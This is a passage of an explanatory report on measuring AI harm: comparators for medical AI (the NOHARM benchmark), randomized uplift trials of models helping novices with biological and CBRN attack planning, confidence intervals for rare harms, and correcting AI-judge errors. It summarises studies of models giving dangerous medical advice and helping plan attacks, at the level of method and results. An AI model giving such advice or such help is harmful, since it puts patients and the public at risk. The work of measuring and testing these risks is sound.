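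The 2026 comparison uses another composite, F1, which combines precision (avoiding inappropriate recommendations) and recall (covering the appropriate ones). A severe error has a weight of 24, a moderate error 8 and a mild error 1. Missing one action whose omission would be severe therefore lowers recall as much as missing three whose omission would be moderate, but only the severe omission adds to the severe-harm rate. We can't calculate a risk difference from F1, because a group of doctors could match a model's F1 and still make severe errors in more or fewer cases.

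The doctors' F1 scores come from a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with access to the model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gain was small compared with the gap between doctors without AI and the leading models working alone. Doctors who used the chat sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good advice it gave them.

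The choice of system matters as much as the choice of comparator. When a clinic gives its doctors a chatbot, the system is the doctors using the chatbot, and their harm rate could be much higher than the chatbot's own. Calculating a number needed to harm (NNH) for the clinic would require the share of plans with a severe error from doctors who use the chatbot and from doctors who don't, on the same kinds of cases.

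According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated or tidied-up cases and do not establish safety in real care. A few comparisons of AI with humans do come from actual use, such as a study in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and a comparison of crash records for self-driving cars and human drivers.

### Which comparator for which decision?

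The right comparator depends on who is deciding.

| Comparator | Who needs it | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A health service whose patients cannot see a specialist | Is the system better than no advice? |
| Web search | A developer releasing a chatbot to the public | What does it add to what people can already look up? |
| A professional | A clinic that may replace or assist its staff | Will patients do better or worse than now? |
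| The previous model | A developer considering an upgrade | Does the new version add or remove harms? |
| A rival model | A buyer choosing between products | Which one causes fewer harms? |

The hospital group Mass General Brigham judges AI tools against its existing workflow, according to The Bandwidth, a newsletter on health AI. The group's chief health information officer, Rebecca Mishuris, said that clinicians sometimes make documentation errors at rates comparable to those of the tools under evaluation. In those cases, requiring perfect notes from the AI would hold it to a standard that the hospital's staff don't meet.

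The realistic comparator is often a mixture, because people would have done different things without the AI tool. Its risk is the average of the alternatives' risks, weighted by how many people would have used each. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool with a severe-harm rate of 10% on cases like NOHARM's. Without the tool, 80% of patients would get a specialist's advice, with a harm rate of 5% (an invented figure), and the other 20% would get nothing, with a rate of 37%. The comparator's risk is then 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 37% = 11.4%. Giving everyone the tool would lower the risk by 1.4 percentage points, for an NNT of about 71.

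If only 10% of patients would have gone without advice, the comparator's risk would be 8.2%. With the same harm rate, the tool would now *raise* the risk by 1.8 points, an NNH of about 56. In both situations, the hospital could do much better by keeping its specialists and giving the tool only to patients who would otherwise get nothing. Their risk would fall by 27 points, an NNT of about 4. The hospital could not learn this by testing the tool alone, because the effect depends on what advice, if any, the tool replaces.

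### People with AI and people with only the internet

In studies of misuse, the baseline is usually a person with a search engine. Developers and governments worry that AI could help people without much training carry out attacks, but much of what a model says is already online. A harm rate for dangerous questions doesn't distinguish answers that give new help from answers that repeat what people could find online. Researchers therefore give some people access to a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. They call the gain from using the model "uplift".

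People use the word "uplift" in several ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of them: the research organisation RAND includes any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute means help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the word for a change in performance from one model version to the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" presumes an improvement, while the effect a trial measures can be zero or negative.

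Trials matter here because a model's test scores may be a poor measure of what a novice can do with it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the researchers who then tested whether such scores carried over to the laboratory.

In that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet, or with the internet alone. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that could be relevant to biological misuse. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk difference was 1.4 percentage points, or one fewer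 success for every 72 people given AI. But with only nine successes in total, this estimate is imprecise. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The models seemed to help a little. On a basic task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That is about one extra success for every seven people, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the other tasks before they failed.

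A result like this goes out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reexamined the trial's transcripts in November 2026 and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so repeating the trial today could well give a different result.

Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). As with a relative risk in medicine, the absolute gain depends on the baseline. AI would have added about 16 correct answers per 100 if the internet-only group had been right 5% of the time, and about 63 if that group had been right 20% of the time. The models working alone often did better than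 the novices who used them, much as models did better than the doctors in the NOHARM study.

The newest controlled study is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It tested a model before release for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The 527 participants, who had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group had only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a crossover group planned with a search engine on one day and revised its plans with the model on another. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI then scored them, and each plan received four to six ratings.

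Gupta and colleagues called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological domain met these conditions. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters, and no domain met the conditions in a repeat test.

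The comparator made a large difference to this result. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the domain, which was above the study's 10% threshold in all four domains. Looking only at the model's answers would therefore have raised concern in every domain, whereas comparing the model with a search engine raised concern in only one.

"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. Some of the scores were experts' estimates of the chance of success, from 0 to 100%. On those, the 10% requirement means ten percentage points, or one extra success for every ten attempts. A model that added five points would count as having no material uplift, but if the experts' estimates were right, it would still mean one extra success for every 20 attempts, which is a lot for a harm that could kill many people. Treating that effect as zero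 in a calculation of expected harms would be a mistake.

The other feature could make the model look more helpful than it is. No group spent a second day revising its plans with only a search engine, so the study can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. In at least one domain, the comparisons for planning from scratch and for revising also showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

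An internet-only control group is becoming difficult to create. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people in a control group may use AI without permission, which makes the measured effect too small. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. A bigger problem is that most people with internet access can now also use several AI models. Comparing a new model with a search engine estimates what AI as a whole adds. To estimate what one more release adds, a developer has to compare the new model with those already available.

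Anthropic used both comparators in one trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, a written virology exercise. According to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the company's April 2026 system card, participants with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for the best-performing version of the new model. Deciding whether to replace Opus 4.6 requires the comparison with that model, while estimating how much AI has changed the risk requires the control group.

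### Can a comparator excuse avoidable harm?

When AMBOSS announced its medical AI tool's 2.9% rate on NOHARM, it compared that figure with the 37% rate for doing nothing. The comparison is accurate, but the makers of the worst system could also truthfully advertise that theirs leads to a potentially severe error in one case out of eight fewer than doing nothing. If the alternative is bad enough, almost any system looks like an improvement, and its makers have less reason to fix the remaining errors.

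Doing nothing is an especially easy baseline to beat on NOHARM, because it counts as every possible error of omission. A system can do worse only by giving dangerous advice to patients who would have been safe without it.

Harm rates reported without a comparator can also mislead. A clinic with no specialists might reject a tool with a 24.6% harm rate even though it would help the clinic's patients. A hospital with excellent specialists might see a 2.9% rate and replace them with a system that does worse. It is better to compare a system with the best alternative the decision-maker could really use. For a hospital that can buy any of the systems Wu and colleagues tested, that alternative is the one with the 2.9% rate. Compared with it, the worst system, at 24.6%, has an NNH of 4.6, however much better it is than doing nothing.

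A developer that compares each model with the previous one can excuse harm more gradually. Suppose that people with only a search engine succeed at some harmful task 5% of the time, and that each new model raises the rate by 2 percentage points. Every release has an NNH of 50 against the model before it, which a developer might consider acceptable. After five releases, the success rate is 15% and the NNH against a search engine is 10. Two rival developers could produce the same drift if each compared its new model with the other's latest. Developers can guard against this by comparing every release with the same fixed baseline as well as with the newest existing model.

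Part of the objection holds even with a fair comparator, because an AI system, like a drug, can endanger some people while it lowers the total. On NOHARM, these are patients who would have been safe with no advice but receive a dangerous recommendation. Suppose they made up a fifth of the worst system's 24.6%, a rough guess based on the share of severe errors that were not omissions. The system would then endanger about 5 patients in every 100 and spare about 17, for the net 12 that gives its NNT of 8. A hospital that wants to protect those 5 has to look at errors of commission separately, and may give them more weight than an equal number of omissions, since those patients would have been better off if nobody had consulted the system.

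## How uncertain is a harm rate, and how far does the uncertainty carry?

A test estimates a harm rate from a sample of responses, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. Everything calculated from the rate is therefore uncertain too, including the expected count, the risk difference and the number needed to harm (NNH). When harms are rare, the highest plausible count for a deployment can be more than ten times the lowest.

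Researchers usually express the uncertainty in a harm rate as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which responses the evaluators tested, not for uncertainty about how often real users make requests like those tested or what they do with the answers.

### Three harms in a thousand

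Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 independent responses from a chatbot and find 3 harmful ones. Most textbooks start with the normal interval, also called the Wald interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of responses, it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 3 harmful responses in 1,000, this gives 0.3% plus or minus 0.34 percentage points, or −0.04% to 0.64%, but a harm rate can't be negative. With no harmful responses, the interval has zero width, which would mean the chatbot is certain never to do harm.

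The Wald formula fails because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few harms also looks more precise than it is. Suppose many evaluators each test 1,000 responses from a chatbot whose true harm rate is 0.3%. About 5% of them would find no harms and 15% would find one, and their 95% Wald intervals would lie entirely below the true rate. A few others would get intervals entirely above it. Only about 80% of all the intervals would contain the true rate.

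The Wilson interval takes the spread from each candidate rate instead. It keeps every rate θ for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, where the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for θ, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial distribution instead of approximating it with a bell curve. For 3 harms in 1,000 responses, the lower end is the harm rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or more harms, and the upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or fewer.

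| Method | 3 harms in 1,000 | 0 harms in 1,000 | How often it captures a true rate of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0% to 0.38% | 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% | 0% to 0.37% | 99% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions per test, the Wald interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, averaged over true scores from 0 to 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary.

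That is good advice for ordinary test scores, but there is a case for Clopper–Pearson when harms are very rare. Its 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, while Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84% at some rates near zero. When Wilson's interval misses at those rates, it overstates the harm, which is the safer mistake.

Over a million responses, the exact interval gives roughly 600 to 8,700 expected harms, with an estimate of 3,000. The actual count would also vary by chance, but if the true expectation were 3,000, the count would usually be within about 110 of it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the size of the test. With 30 harms in 10,000 responses, the range would narrow to between 2,000 and 4,300 per million, and with 300 in 100,000, to between 2,700 and 3,400.

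### No harms in a thousand

If evaluators find no harmful responses, they can still calculate how high the harm rate might be. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no harms in 1,000 independent responses is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, because at any higher rate, 1,000 responses would include at least one harm more than 95% of the time. A deployment of a million responses could therefore have up to about 3,000 expected harms.

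The general shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/n after n responses without a harm. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, which changes the 3 to about 3.7, so the table gives 0.37% for the same result.

To show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below one in a million, evaluators need about 3 million independent responses without a single harm. If one response is harmful, they need about 4.7 million in total. A chatbot with a true rate of one in two million meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of producing 3 million responses without a harm. To pass that test 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about one in 58 million. Evaluators usually need methods other than counting harms to support claims about such low rates.

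### A difference that could go either way

A number needed to harm (NNH) depends on two estimated rates, so it is less certain than either. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3 on 15 questions, written for the study, like those patients ask after testing positive for high-risk human papillomavirus. Each model answered every question three times, giving 45 responses per model. Five gynaecologists who didn't know which model had written a response judged whether it was potentially harmful, and the majority decided.

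ChatGPT gave 3 potentially harmful responses (6.7%) and DeepSeek gave 7 (15.6%). The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −13.3 to 31.1. The number needed to harm (NNH) for using DeepSeek instead of ChatGPT is 1/0.089, or about 11.

The plausible values run from an NNH of 3.2, through infinity, to a number needed to treat (NNT) of 7.5, because the interval for the difference includes zero. As the difference shrinks from 31.1 points to zero, the NNH rises from 3.2, through the estimate of 11, toward infinity. Below zero, DeepSeek is the safer model, and the NNT falls from infinity to 7.5 at −13.3 points. Taking the reciprocal of each end of the difference's interval gives 1/0.311 = 3.2 and 1/−0.133 = −7.5, but the NNH interval can't be written as "−7.5 to 3.2" because that would leave out the estimate of 11.

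The statistician Douglas Altman proposed a notation for this, with NNTB for the number needed to treat for one person to benefit and NNTH for the number needed to treat for one person to be harmed. In his notation, the result is NNTH 11 (NNTH 3.2 to ∞ to NNTB 7.5). Root and Smeeth's example is physiotherapy for a sprained ankle, which raised the share of patients with a good recovery by 6 points (−3 to 15). The number needed to treat is then 16.7 (NNTH 33.3 to ∞ to NNTB 6.7), and they find the interval for the difference much easier to understand.

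Researchers can make mistakes with this notation too. Buonaiuto and colleagues, who write an NNTH as a negative number, report a three-year NNT of 13 for the breast cancer trial NeoSphere, with an interval of −6 to ∞ to 66. As differences in risk, those limits are −16.7 and 1.5 points, a range that excludes the estimate of 7.7 points. Someone probably swapped the signs, since a range of −1.5 to 16.7 would include the estimate. The mistake would have been obvious if they had reported the interval as a difference in risk.

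This is another reason to calculate with the risk difference and convert it to an NNH only at the end, if at all. For 1,000 questions like those in the papillomavirus study, DeepSeek would be expected to give 89 more potentially harmful answers than ChatGPT, but the true figure might be anything from 133 fewer to 311 more.

The simplest interval for a difference between two independent rates extends the Wald formula:

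(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

It has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate. Buonaiuto and colleagues therefore use the Newcombe–Wilson method, which builds the interval from the Wilson limits of the two rates. If those limits are l₁ and u₁ for the first rate and l₂ and u₂ for the second, the difference d = p₁ − p₂ lies between

d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

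Suppose one chatbot gives 36 harmful responses in 1,000 and another gives 20. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.1, so there is fairly good evidence that the first chatbot is worse. This is true even though their separate Wilson intervals, 2.6% to 4.9% and 1.3% to 3.1%, overlap, which people often take to mean that the models might be equally safe. The first chatbot's NNH against the second is about 62, with an interval from 32 to about 700. The upper limit is so high because the smallest plausible difference is close to zero.

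Confirming a small reduction in a rare harm requires a large test. A developer would need about 23,500 independent responses from each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has cut a harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the developer tested only 1,000 responses from each and found 2 harms in the old version and 1 in the new, the observed rate would fall by the expected 50%, but this would be almost no evidence that the true rate had fallen.

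### Repeated answers to the same question

The formulas above assume that every response is independent, but evaluators often run the same question several times. In the papillomavirus study, the simple formula for 45 independent responses per model would put the difference between −4.0 and 21.7 points. Hao and colleagues allowed for the grouping of responses by question and got a much wider interval, almost identical to what the formula would give for 15 responses per model (−13.4 to 31.2). Asking each question three times therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the comparison of harm.

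Statisticians call such groups clusters and use the intraclass correlation, ρ, to measure how alike the members of a cluster are. It is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if answers to the same question always get the same result.

The correlation determines how much repeated runs are worth. Suppose evaluators run each of k cases m times, with a harm rate of p. Each result has variance p(1 − p), and any two results from the same case have covariance ρp(1 − p). The total for one case then has variance

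mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by m² gives the variance of that case's average. Dividing by k gives the variance of the overall rate:

(p(1 − p)/km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for km independent results. The other part, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, a measure from survey research. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers, and answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were as informative as about 407 independent ones.

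Ignoring clusters made NOHARM, the benchmark of medical advice, look far more precise than it was. In its December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues reported a severe-harm rate of 22.2% for the worst model, with an interval of 21.6% to 22.8% from repeated runs on the same 100 cases. That interval reflects only the variation between runs, but a hospital needs to know how much the rate might change with different cases, since its future patients won't be the ones in the benchmark.

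The 2026 version fixes this by calculating intervals with a cluster bootstrap. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results from the same case. The bootstrap draws ten cases at random from the ten in each specialty, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each case it draws. It then calculates the overall rate and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval.

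The design effect shows roughly how this would have affected the older result. Suppose, for illustration, that each case had 20 runs and the correlations from the later version applied.

| Correlation within a case | Design effect | What 2,000 results are worth | Interval around 22.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | ±5.9 points |
| 0.85 | 17.2 | 117 | ±7.5 points |

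The published interval was only ±0.6 points, narrower than 2,000 fully independent results would give. Running each of the 100 cases once would give about ±8.1 points, and at the highest correlation, 19 more runs per case would barely narrow that. However many runs are added, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, where k is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. For 100 cases, that limit is between 118 and 200, so Wu and colleagues would need more cases to get a more precise rate.

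The same correlations would leave the best 2026 system's rate of 2.9% quite uncertain. Each case in that version has 11 variants, counting the original. If the correlations hold for severe errors this rare, the Wilson interval calculated with the effective sample size would run from about 1% to between 6% and 8%. The system might give anywhere from 10 to 80 plans with a severe error over 1,000 similar cases.

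Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found similar problems in common tests of language models. One of them, DROP, asks many questions about each passage of text. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the answers gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent ones. Miller also shows that repeating each question has diminishing returns. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a second run of each cuts the variance by a third, but unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds.

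The correlation between repeated responses to the same case can differ greatly between models on the same test. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 54 difficult emergency cases three times on each of six models. GPT-5.1 gave dangerous advice in 12 of its 162 responses, each to a different case. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 11 responses, but these came from only five cases, and in two of those all three responses were dangerous.

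Liu and colleagues treat all 162 responses as independent, which gives intervals of 4.3% to 12.5% for GPT-5.1 and 3.8% to 11.7% for DeepSeek. Assuming independence seems reasonable for GPT-5.1. For DeepSeek, the counts imply a correlation of about 0.7 and an effective sample of 67 responses, so the interval should be roughly 3% to 15%.

Even methods that account for clustering become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, statistical tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals adjusted for clustering were too narrow in small evaluations. Hao and colleagues had only 15 questions, so even their very wide interval may be too narrow.

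Comparing models on the same questions can make the result more precise. If both models tend to do badly on the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's, question by question. Miller recommends this for all comparisons of two models on one test. On NOHARM, a paired comparison showed no statistically significant difference among the four clinical AI tools, which had the lowest severe-harm rates. The tool with the 2.9% rate may therefore be no safer than the other three.

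### When the judge is wrong

A larger test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct mistakes by the judge that labels the responses. For rare harms, the worst problem is usually safe responses that the judge labels as harmful. If a chatbot's true harm rate is 0.05%, and an AI judge catches every harmful response but also flags 0.5% of the safe ones, the measured rate will average about 0.55%, or 11 times the true rate.

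| Of 100,000 responses | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Safe | 500 | 99,450 | 99,950 |
| Total | 550 | 99,450 | 100,000 |

The judge is right about 99.5% of responses, but ten of every eleven flags are false. The measured harm rate is therefore 0.55%, 11 times the true rate. Over a million responses, the evaluators would predict 5,500 harms instead of 500. Their 95% interval would be about 0.51% to 0.60%, and testing more responses would only narrow it around the wrong value.

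When harms are rare, an AI judge's false flags can outnumber its correct ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that look for faulty citations, and estimates that if 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. Pinterest uses an AI judge to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that for rare violations, the company worries more about false flags than about missed violations. Missing 10% of violations lowers the estimate by 10%, but if the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable content roughly doubles the estimate.

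Evaluators can correct the measured rate if they know how often the judge errs. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, meaning the share of harmful responses it flags, and f the share of safe responses it flags. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is sθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

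For the judge in the table, this is (0.55% − 0.5%)/(1 − 0.005), or 0.05%, which is the true rate.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate s and f by having people label some of the responses. Suppose people identify 1,000 safe responses and the judge flags 5 of them. The exact interval for f is 0.16% to 1.16%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.39%, nearly eight times the true rate. To estimate f to within 0.025 percentage points, evaluators would need about 300,000 hand-labelled safe responses.

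Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. If people have labelled m₀ safe and m₁ harmful responses to calibrate the judge, and q is the measured rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁)/(s − f)²

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so the uncertainty about false flags matters most. Evaluators should then spend nearly all of their labelling effort on safe responses.

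Having people review everything the judge flags takes less work. In the table, they would read 550 responses and find the 50 that are truly harmful. They would also have to look for harms the judge missed. If they read 3,000 unflagged responses and found no harm, then by the rule of three, the harm rate among all such responses could still be as high as 0.1%. That would mean up to about 100 missed harms, twice as many as they found among the flagged responses.

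A safety check that misses harms can make a system look perfect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated safety gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate of at most 3%. But people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. An AI judge had often noted such problems, but its quality scores didn't affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the rate of these defects, because the gate's results don't depend on whether they are present.

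Asking the same AI judge several times doesn't help much either, because a judge that misunderstands a response usually does so again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each of 150 answers ten times. The repeated judgments had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten of them gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments.

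Judge error distorts a risk difference less, provided the judge has the same error rates on both models. If one chatbot's true harm rate is 0.05% and another's is 0.10%, the judge in the table would measure about 0.55% and 0.60%, so the second chatbot would look only 9% worse instead of twice as bad. But the difference would still be about 0.05 percentage points, which gives the correct NNH of about 2,000. In general, the measured difference is the true difference times (s − f). A judge that caught only 80% of harms and had few false flags would make the NNH about 25% too high.

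This stops working if the judge treats the models differently. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of one chatbot's safe responses and 0.6% of the other's, perhaps because of their writing styles, it would add a false difference of 0.1 percentage points, twice the real one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. On a set of biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On these questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could confidently rank the less accurate model higher.

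Fiedler also warns that the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one when s − f is small, because the correction divides by it. He recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

Many studies report only how well the judge agrees with people, which isn't enough to make the correction. NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.804 against 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those scores don't separate false flags from missed harms. Wu and colleagues say the grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. This would raise the AI systems' harm rates but not the 37% rate for doing nothing, since a plan to do nothing implies no action. The systems may therefore prevent more potential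 harm, compared with doing nothing, than the published rates suggest.

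## How does a test result become an estimate for actual use?

Even a precise and correctly judged harm rate applies only to requests like those in the test. To estimate how many people a chatbot will injure, an evaluator also needs to know how often users make such requests and what they do with the answers. One approach is to split the path from use to injury into steps, estimate each one, and multiply:

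expected injuries = N × c × f × a × h

Here N is the number of conversations in the deployment, and c is the share of them in a risky category, such as questions about combining medicines. The failure rate f is the share of those risky conversations in which the chatbot gives a harmful answer. Finally, a is the share of harmful answers that users act on, and h is the chance of injury when they do.

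An invented chatbot might have these figures for a year:

| Step | Share | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | | 10,000,000 |
| About combining medicines | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| Harmful answer | 2% | 400 |
| User acts on it | 25% | 100 |
| Injury | 10% | 10 |

The safety test provides only the 2%. Applying it to all 10 million conversations would give 200,000 harmful answers, which is 20,000 times the estimated number of injuries. Ignoring how rare the category is accounts for a factor of 500, and treating every harmful answer as an injury accounts for the remaining factor of 40.

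Some of the 10 injuries might have happened without the chatbot, because its users would have looked for advice elsewhere. If 60 of the 20,000 would then have acted on equally dangerous advice, 6 injuries would have happened anyway. The chatbot therefore adds 4 injuries, or one per 2.5 million conversations, a figure called the number needed to harm (NNH).

The steps don't have to be independent, but an evaluator has to measure each share among the cases that remain from the step before. Say that 16,000 of the 20,000 people are curious and 4,000 are determined to try a combination. The determined people press harder, so the chatbot gives harmful answers to 6% of them and 1% of the others, or 240 + 160 = 400 people. If 40% of the determined and 2.5% of the curious act on a harmful answer, the total is 96 + 4 = 100, as in the table, or 25% of those who received one. If the evaluator instead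 averaged those percentages over all 20,000 people, the share would be 10%, and the forecast would be 4 injuries instead of 10.

### How common are risky requests?

Most safety benchmarks stop at a pass-or-fail rate, as the review of 210 benchmarks found. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying that rate by the category's prevalence in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

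The refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences came from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected non-refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
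| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates are fairly similar, but the expected number of non-refusals is about a thousand times higher for sexual content than for self-harm.

These figures follow the paper's appendix because the refusal rates and results for the last two categories are evidently swapped in its main table. The main table lists 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but applying the formula to that table's own refusal rates and prevalences gives about 1,500 and 9,000. In the appendix, the two refusal rates are the other way round, and the formula gives 1,200 for violence and 11,500 for sexual content. The mistake is still in the paper's revised version, and a developer who relied on the main table would work on the wrong category first.

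The corrected numbers have weaknesses too. The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal, including harmless ones. It also assumes that requests in a benchmark category resemble the real requests in the WildChat category of the same name. If the benchmark's requests about violence are more extreme than the ones people usually send, the refusal rate on real requests could be quite different. The model and the usage data also date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is useful only as an illustration.

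In a newer example, from the revised version of the paper, Yu and colleagues start from an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice. They multiply this by an assumed number of conversations a month, each chatbot's reach among teenagers, and the prevalence of each problem. For suicide attempts that caused an injury, this gives 46,200 conversations a month with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For both models, 12.5% of responses fell below the standard for a good response. But when Yu and colleagues multiply the number of conversations by severity and by how far the responses fell short, GPT-5.6 Sol's total "burden" is about 14 times Claude's.

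That gap comes entirely from how many teenagers use each product. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's burden was about a third lower than Claude's (0.34 against 0.52). A parent choosing a chatbot would need the per-conversation figure, while a health agency deciding which company to approach first would need the total.

Both totals rest on rough inputs, and neither is a count of injured teenagers. The number of conversations a month is assumed, and the prevalences come from a survey of teenagers' behaviour. The share of teenagers who have had a problem may differ from the share of conversations about it. These errors affect both chatbots equally, so the ratio of 14 is more reliable than either total. The entry for Google's Gemini is harder to trust because the paper lists 14,000 conversations a month, while the same formula gives about 7,800 for its stated reach of 10%.

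### Tests built to provoke failure

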